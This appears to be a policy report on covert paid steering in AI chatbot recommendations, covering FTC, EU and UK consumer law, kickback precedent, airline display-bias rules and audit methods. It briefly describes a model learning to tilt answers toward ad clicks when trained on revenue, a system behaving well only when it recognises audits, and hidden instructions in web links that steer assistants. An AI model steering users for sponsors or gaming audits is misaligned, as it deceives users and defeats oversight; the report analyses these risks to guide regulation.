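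Under the FTC's endorsement guides, an endorser must also clearly disclose a connection with the seller if consumers wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much they trust the endorsement. The 2023 version includes endorsers that only appear to be people or institutions, so the guides could plausibly cover a chatbot that is paid to praise clinic B. But the guides only interpret existing law, so the FTC would still have to prove deception.

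The penalty for a first offence may not deter a large company. An operator earning $300 a booking would recover the $350,000 that LendEDU paid in fewer than 1,200 bookings. A company that later breaks the FTC's order risks much more, because the penalty applies to each violation, and in 2020 the FTC put the maximum at $43,280.

### Paid rankings in Europe and Britain

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more specific. Since 2022, it has banned traders from giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing ads and payments for a higher ranking. The 2019 law that added the ban mentions increased commissions as an example of such payments, and defines ranking by how prominent a product is, whatever technology the trader uses.

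The question "Which clinic near me does this operation?" looks very much like a search query, even if the user types it into a chatbot. An operator that ranked clinic B first for $300 would therefore probably have to disclose the payment. The rule fits less well when money affects the conversation before any ranking, as with the loaded questions in Li's experiment. A regulator would then probably have to rely on the directive's general ban on misleading practices.

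The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users when something is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and why they are seeing it. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and distributes it to the public. A chatbot that answers users privately doesn't obviously fit that definition.

Search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also keep a public database of their ads once the European Commission designates them as very large. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, enough to qualify. The database would help researchers find labelled ads, but an operator that secretly sold its answers would be unlikely to list them.

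The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with problems such as manipulative design and influencer marketing. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on the text, so the Act is not yet law.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 forbids businesses from omitting information that consumers need if the omission is likely to change an average consumer's decision. Failing to mention a $300 commission from a recommended clinic would be a strong example. The Act also bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content, though an operator could dispute whether a chatbot's answer is editorial content. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to enforce these rules without going to court, and it can fine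 a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An AI company would have far more reason to fear a fine of that size than a fine the size of LendEDU's.

Britain's advertising code separately requires that consumers can easily recognise ads as ads. The Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces the code, applies this to websites that earn commissions through affiliate links, so it could reasonably treat a chatbot's commission links the same way. It can order an advertiser to change or withdraw an ad, publicise its decision and refer persistent offenders to other authorities, but it can't issue fines.

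These consumer laws generally don't ban recommendations that the operator clearly labels as paid. If users behave like Salvi and colleagues' book readers, an operator could follow the rules and still steer many of them.

### An opioid maker inside the medical record

American kickback law can ban the payment itself, even when the recipient is a software company. Practice Fusion's medical-records software was free to doctors. The company supported itself through drug advertising, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2020). Its finances therefore resembled those of a free assistant that depends on sponsors.

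An electronic health record company asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to add an alert to its software. According to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020), the alert encouraged the doctor to assess the patient's pain, and if the score was above a certain level, the software offered a menu of treatments that included "Opioid Therapy". The government alleged that the companies had added this option without regard to whether the patient had a condition that called for extended-release opioids, the long-acting kind the maker wanted to sell.

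According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had told the maker that the extra prescriptions would make the alert a good investment. Practice Fusion gave up the payment and agreed to a criminal fine of about $25.4 million, some 25 times what it had been paid.

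The company paid another $118.6 million to settle civil claims. Some concerned alerts for other drug companies under thirteen further deals, but others concerned false statements about what the software could do, so the civil sum doesn't show what the kickbacks alone would have cost.

The Anti-Kickback Statute applied because Practice Fusion knowingly took money to increase sales of a particular kind of drug, and federal health programmes paid for some of the prescriptions. It applied even though the doctors received none of the money and remained free to prescribe something else, because the statute covers anyone who takes money to recommend a purchase.

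The same law could therefore apply if a Medicare patient asks a consumer assistant where to have an operation and clinic B pays the assistant's operator $300 for recommending it. Practice Fusion's alerts went to doctors rather than patients, but the statute does not distinguish between the two.

An operator might reply that it was only advertising the clinic. In *United States v. Sorensen* (2025), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a man whose company supplied orthopaedic braces and had paid marketing firms to find Medicare patients. The court reasoned that these firms had no real influence over the doctors who decided whether to prescribe them. An operator that sold the clinic a separate ad could make a similar argument, but it would be less convincing if the clinic had paid for the assistant's recommendation and the patient relied on the assistant to choose for her.

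The statute would not cover many other payments, including those for flights, books and privately funded surgery. It also requires the government to prove that the operator acted knowingly and wilfully, which would be difficult if the operator had begun steering users unintentionally, by keeping whichever wording sold most.

To prevent a repeat, the settlement required Practice Fusion to hire an independent organisation to review every sponsored alert, rather than relying on disclosure. The company could not use an alert without that organisation's approval. It also had to publish documents about its conduct on a website.

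### Letters and bills in Washington

On 22 January 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, about advertising in their chatbots. Markey (2026) warned that a company could take money to train its model more heavily on certain commercial content, and that users might have no way of knowing. He asked whether the companies had made or planned to make advertising deals that would affect how their models were trained or what they recommended.

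Markey also asked OpenAI how it would check that its disclosures worked, and whether it would promise not to make secret deals that steered users through the way it trained its models. OpenAI's public statements mostly describe where an ad appears on the screen, and these questions go beyond that.

According to the letters, the FTC had deleted earlier guidance from its website, including a warning that companies could make a promotion look like a friend's recommendation. The deletion doesn't change the law on deception, but it may suggest that the agency now gives the problem lower priority.

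Senator Markey's letters gave the companies until 12 February to answer, and OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February. A letter from a single senator can't compel a company to answer, and Senator Markey's office (2026) reported no replies when it mentioned the letters again in March. The companies have answered some of his questions through public promises, but OpenAI's promise leaves room for a commercial deal that doesn't involve an ad.

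A bill that Representative Magaziner introduced in August would require AI companies to disclose clearly when a commercial arrangement influenced a response (Representative Magaziner's office, *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose*, 2026). The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, 2026).

This would close a gap left by the LendEDU case, because the government would no longer have to show that users expected unpaid advice, though it would still have to discover the payment.

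Congress has considered stricter rules for children. Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, introduced in March, would ban chatbots from showing ads to minors and let the FTC, state attorneys general and private individuals enforce the ban. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a June bill, would prohibit advertising targeted at children. The CHATBOT Act, introduced in April, focuses on parental controls but would also affect advertising, and it was not law in July, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* (2026).

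Another bill is aimed at older users, who are more likely to need the kind of operation clinic B sells. It would set transparency and consumer protection requirements for chatbots, and has been with a Senate committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026). State legislators have also introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills this year, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) that companies will increasingly face different rules in different states.

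## What rules could be enforced, and where does the medical comparison fail?

A person asking for advice is in much the same position whether a doctor or an AI assistant earns the commission. She can't judge the recommendation well, probably trusts it, and doesn't see the $300 that clinic B pays. The comparison is weaker for the adviser, because an assistant's operator differs from a doctor in ways that make paid steering more dangerous but also, in some respects, easier to prevent or prove.

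A doctor who has agreed to take a clinic's money knows about it when advising patients, but an operator can keep information about payments out of its AI model by selling ads through a separate system and leaving sponsors' names out of the model's instructions and training. This protects the user only if the payments also don't affect the sources the model uses.

Surgeons in Buffalo had to win over family doctors one at a time, but an operator can change millions of conversations in an afternoon by adding a sentence to its instructions. Even a small change can matter, according to Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, because an assistant reads only the highest-scoring pages it finds. A slightly better score can push a page over the cutoff and into the answers many people receive.

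Software is also much easier to test than a doctor. Lu's experiment in Beijing took 196 hospital visits, while an investigator can ask an assistant the same patient's question thousands of times. The operator's instructions and ranking scores are also written down, at least if the law makes the operator keep them.

Operators are harder to punish than doctors. The GMC can end a doctor's career by taking away their licence, but an operator doesn't need a medical licence to recommend a clinic. Deterrence therefore depends on fines and the chance of getting caught. If paid steering earns an operator $30 million and regulators catch one offender in ten, any fine below $300 million leaves the average offender better off. The CMA can fine a company 10% of its turnover, which could reach that level for a large operator, but a payment like LendEDU's $350,000 would be far too small.

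Finally, ads may fund access for people who would not pay. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of OpenAI's users who subscribe at only 5%, and OpenAI says in its ad policy that one purpose of its advertising is to widen access to AI. Wider access is a fair reason to allow ads that are separate from the answers, but a weaker reason to let advertisers pay to influence the answers themselves.

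### The screens that airlines owned

Airline reservation systems are a closer precedent for AI assistants than doctors are in one respect, because software ranked the options and a travel agent passed on whatever came first to a traveller who did not see the screen. Airlines began offering these systems to US travel agents in 1976–77. American Airlines owned Sabre and United owned Apollo, and by 1984 airlines owned five of the six systems.

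The owners used this position to list their own flights above better ones, enter their own fare cuts first, and sometimes delete a competitor's sale fares. A 1981 study by Sabre found that over half of its sales came from the first line of the display and almost 92% from the first screen, according to the Department of Justice (2003).

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned biased displays. Systems could still choose how to rank flights, but they could not use the airline's identity as a factor. The owners' advantage lasted for a while, and the systems' own estimates put the extra revenue from bias at $900 million to $1.5 billion in 1988. Some of that revenue may have come from subtler favours, such as more reliable information about the owner's free seats. *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, still called for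 better monitoring and an end to the remaining biases. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over the rules, renewed them that year with some changes.

Apollo's display then used a criterion that had much the same effect without naming an airline. It favoured connecting flights, which the big network airlines offered, over one-stop flights by smaller competitors. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) gives the example of an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to Burbank, which could appear well below connections that left up to an hour earlier and landed later. Alaska estimated that the display would cost it $15 million a year.

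The department tightened its rules in response. It also pointed out in the Federal Register (1997) that it could use its general power against unfair and deceptive practices to pursue ranking abuses the rules had missed. An AI operator could copy Apollo by telling its model to favour clinics with short waiting lists, knowing that clinic B has the shortest. Drafters won't think of every criterion, so any ban on paid ranking needs a similar general clause.

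By 2003 the Department of Justice judged that the rules against bias in airline reservation systems had achieved their goals "without significant enforcement problems", although other rules, meant to weaken the systems' market power, had failed. It recommended keeping the ban on bias, but the Department of Transportation let it lapse on 31 July 2004. By then US airlines had sold the systems and were selling more and more tickets on their own websites.

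After the airlines sold the systems, an operator that no longer belonged to United had no reason of its own to favour United, but it could sell the top line to whichever airline paid most. In medical terms, commissions could replace self-referral. Some operators were already asking for the freedom to sell bias. The Department of Transportation accepted that they would probably do so if the ban ended at once, and hoped that six months' notice and the growth of the internet would limit the harm.

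In 2011 the Department of Transportation's enforcement office warned that it would treat undisclosed bias as deceptive, and the department's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) made this a rule. A website could now favour an airline as long as it stated prominently, at the top of the first results, that the order was not neutral. Over 32 years, the United States had gone from a ban to no specific rule and then to a disclosure requirement.

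The first ban shows that regulators can police rankings in software, but they had advantages that they might lack with AI assistants. There were only a few systems, each with a fixed display that anyone at a travel agency could see, and airlines such as Alaska had the money and data to complain. An assistant writes a new answer every time, and clinic A may never learn that it no longer appears in those answers.

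### Five possible rules

| Rule | How it would work | Likely evasion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on each paid recommendation | The user discounts the advice or asks elsewhere | Sponsors pay for emphasis or omissions instead of a mention | Labels on harmless items dull attention |
| Disclosure of the amount and its effect on ranking | The user learns what an unpaid answer would have been | A flat monthly fee replaces the $300 | The operator has to produce a second, unpaid ranking |
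| Public register of sponsor payments | Researchers compare deals with answers | The money goes through an agency or a tool's owner | Sponsors learn what their rivals pay |
| Compulsory separation of ads from answers | Sponsors' money can't reach the answer | The operator tilts answers to win clicks on the ads | Less revenue, and regular inspection |
| Ban on payment for answer content | The contract alone proves a breach | Sponsors pay outside firms to influence the assistant | Lost commissions, and disputes over what counts |

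A website can tag one hotel out of ten as sponsored, but as *TourMart* points out, there is no listing left to tag once an assistant has reduced the ten to a sentence of advice. Paid influence can also work without naming a product or brand. Qiu and Mei imagine supplement makers paying an assistant to answer questions about tiredness by suggesting vitamin deficiencies instead of lifestyle changes.

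An operator could respond by labelling almost everything. If 30 of every 100 recommendations carry a label, but payment has changed only three of those 30, a user who checks each label will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten and will sensibly stop checking. The Department of Transportation had a similar concern in 2016, when it decided not to make travel sites warn that they didn't sell every airline's tickets. It worried that travellers whose results were already complete might waste time searching elsewhere and lose the fare they had found.

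Wen and colleagues would therefore label an answer only when there are clear signs of a commercial tie, such as an affiliate link or a sponsorship tag in a source's code, and would test the wording on users first. To the objection that labels will always be unreliable, they reply that this is a reason to use them narrowly. Narrow labels would reduce the clutter, but a dishonest sponsor could avoid them by removing the signs they depend on.

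Disclosing the amount and its effect would be far more informative. The notice might read "Clinic B pays us $300 per booking, and we would otherwise have suggested clinic A." The user would then know how large the bias is, which participants in the coin-jar experiments did not. Some operators might give up the payment rather than show the notice.

Clinic B could avoid it by paying $3,000 a month for "partnership services", which has no obvious price per recommendation. The operator could also choose a version of the unpaid ranking in which B already did well. When the Department of Transportation asked about disclosing airlines' payments to travel agents, consumer groups supported disclosure, but the agents' association replied that any mention of the payments would make agents look untrustworthy. Some agents added that the payments let them serve clients more cheaply. They may have been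 right about some bookings, and the mortgage experiment showed that a notice can scare people away from the better deal.

A public register of payments would let an investigator start with the clinics that pay instead of testing every clinic in the city. It would also create an offence that is easy to prove. One bank record would be enough to show that an operator took $300 without registering it, and nobody would have to show that the money changed an answer.

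Compulsory separation relies on the operator's ability to keep information about sponsors from the model. OpenAI already forbids advertisers to imitate ChatGPT's look or voice. A legal rule would also need to keep sponsor information out of the model's instructions, search rankings, notes about the user and training. Training is the difficult part. If the operator rewards the model for the money a conversation brings in, the model may learn to write answers that make people more likely to click the ad below, even if nobody told it who the sponsors were.

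When separation works, an ad is like a good position on a supermarket shelf, because the shopper can still see the whole shelf and choose a cheaper brand. In 2004, when some commenters defended the sale of display bias, the Department of Transportation contrasted these shoppers with travellers, who never saw the travel agent's screen.

The simplest rule to state is a ban on payment for answer content. The Department of Justice once favoured a similar "zero price" rule for airline reservation systems, which would have barred them from taking money from airlines and made them charge travel agents instead. No airline could then have paid to push a competitor down the screen, so the department thought some of the other rules might become unnecessary. It expected the Department of Transportation to reject the idea, which never became law.

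A payment ban would be easier to defend if it covered only health, finance and law, where people find advice hardest to judge and mistakes do the most harm. Someone booking a flight can protect herself fairly well by asking for a comparison table, but *Just Ask for a Table* identifies harmful sponsored products as an exception, and the payday loans in the flight researchers' experiments belong to finance. OpenAI already restricts ads on all three subjects. For example, it accepts ads for legal services only from licensed American professionals. An operator that can sort ads by subject could apply a payment ban the same way.

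People would argue about borderline cases, such as a mattress for someone with a bad back. Mistakes in these cases would not matter much, because the operator could still sell the mattress company a separate ad.

The more serious evasion is for clinic B to stop paying the operator and hire somebody else. Wen and colleagues describe a growing business in "generative engine optimization", writing and spreading web pages so that assistants will find and repeat them. Much of this is harmless, such as making a clinic's prices easier to find. But they also cite a Microsoft report of hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links, designed to steer assistants towards particular companies. A ban on paying operators would not stop any of this, and Qiu and Mei warn that even an assistant without ads is exposed to it. The ban would at least put the operator on the user's side, because the operator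 would no longer earn anything from sponsors for tolerating such tricks.

### An audit with 400 pairs of questions

An investigator with access to the operator's system can ask a question twice, once with clinic B's deal switched on and once with it switched off, changing nothing else. Answers vary by chance, so some pairs of answers will differ even if the deal has no effect, but those differences should favour clinic B about as often as they hurt it.

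Suppose the investigator runs 400 such pairs, and the recommendation is the same in 340. In 40 pairs clinic B is recommended only when the deal is on, and in the other 20 only when it is off. The deal has gained clinic B a net 20 recommendations, or 5 percentage points. If the deal had no effect, each of the 60 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and 40 or more would favor clinic B less than 1% of the time.

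The investigator has to decide in advance what would count as a breach. If the threshold is 37 of the 60 changes, she will wrongly accuse an honest operator in slightly under 5% of audits and catch a true 5-point effect about four times in five. Across 200 honest deals, that means up to 10 false accusations. If she tests the suspects again with new questions, fewer than one false accusation would remain on average.

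To detect an effect as small as 1 point just as reliably, she would need far more questions, roughly 7,000 pairs. That is still worth doing, because a 1-point shift over a million conversations moves 10,000 patients, who would bring in $3 million in commissions if they all booked.

*TourMart* tested this kind of audit with simulated travellers, who read a travel agent's message and accepted or refused the trip. In 143 pairs, messages from an assistant that knew about its commissions led to a net 11 more acceptances than plain descriptions of the same trips. Chance would rarely produce a rise that large, 7.7 percentage points. With a second model playing the travellers, the rise was 3.5 points, and 143 pairs were too few to rule out chance. A longer run of 270 pairs produced eight changes, all towards accepting, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

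These figures don't measure the effect of commissions alone. The test compared a sales message with a bare list of facts, so ordinary sales talk may account for some of the difference. It also used travellers who were already close to changing their minds. A regulator's test should keep the sales talk the same in both versions and change only who pays.

Researchers outside the company can't switch the deal off, but they could compare answers before and after it appears in a public register. They would have to allow for a lot of noise. When Wen and colleagues slightly reworded 30 questions, the Gemini models cited a different set of websites for every question. Repeating the tests is cheap, since Wen and colleagues estimate that an audit through the companies' public interfaces costs about $50 to $300. An operator might recognise the tests and behave well only during them, so investigators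 should also use ordinary accounts and, where the law allows, records of real conversations.

### Contracts, detectors and insiders

Inspectors may be able to prove paid steering from the operator's files, without statistics. If an instruction names clinic B and a contract pays the operator $300 a booking, they need little more proof. A law could require operators to keep dated copies of their instructions, ranking formulas and sponsor contracts, and a record of what they rewarded during training. Inspectors would still depend on the operator to hand over everything, and would have to recognise a commission listed in the contract as a technology fee.

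Software can also look for hidden ads in the answers. Heineking and colleagues trained seven detectors on answers from real AI search services, with ads inserted by language models. They then changed the style of the ads, as an advertiser trying to escape detection would. Covert ads that gave rational reasons for buying were the hardest to spot.

The best detector caught 99.8% of the original ads and still caught 98.9% of these covert ones when newer models wrote them. A simpler detector, light enough to run easily on a user's own device, fell from 91% to 43%. Ad blockers for chatbots would need to be light, so at present the people who most want this protection would have to rely on the weaker detector.

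Even the best detector would raise mostly false alarms if hidden ads were rare. Its published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 answers without ads. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a hidden ad. In 100,000 answers, the detector would find nearly all of the 100 ads but also flag about 220 answers without ads, so two alarms in three would be false. An investigator could use it to decide where to look, but a regulator couldn't fine anyone based on its results alone.

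The detectors also learned from synthetic ads that promote a particular product. They can't distinguish paid praise from sincere praise, and if clinic B has paid to keep clinic A out of the answer, the omission leaves no text for them to detect.

Insiders may be the best source of evidence. A secret commission in Buffalo involved two doctors, who both profited. An operator's deal with a clinic would probably pass through salespeople, lawyers and engineers, most of whom would get no share of the $300 and some of whom would dislike what they were building. The reward that drew Andrew Shea to report the Medicare brokers exists only because federal money was at stake. Someone who exposed paid steering towards privately funded surgery could not claim it, so a new rule would need its own reward.

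### The case for leaving it to competition

These rules may be unnecessary. Anthropic promises that Claude will stay free of ads, OpenAI's more expensive plans don't have them, and a user who distrusts one assistant can ask another the same question within a minute. A company that competes on trust also has good reason to expose a rival that sells recommendations. Regulation costs money and can make today's designs hard to change. The Department of Justice argued in 2003 that the government should regulate only where companies have lasting market power and a rule would work without imposing large costs. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, opposed the 2016 airline rule partly because most people check several sites before buying a ticket.

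The argument is convincing for visible ads, because people who find them annoying can leave and operators know it. It is much less convincing for hidden payments, for a reason the Department of Transportation gave in 2004. A traveller who got a bad flight could have gone to another travel agent, but she would first have had to find out that a biased screen had hidden a better flight. She would more probably have assumed that the better flight was sold out. A patient whose assistant never mentioned clinic A is in much the same position.

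Asking a second assistant helps only if it draws on different sources. If both assistants rely on the same search results or the same tool that lists clinic B first, they will agree, and the patient will feel more confident than she should.

Competition could even make hidden payments more attractive. If users punish operators for visible ads, an operator that needs the money may prefer hidden ones, which did not hurt the chatbot's ratings in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Ad-free companies would have a better chance of winning customers through honesty if independent auditors published paired test results for every large assistant, so that users could compare how much payments changed the answers.
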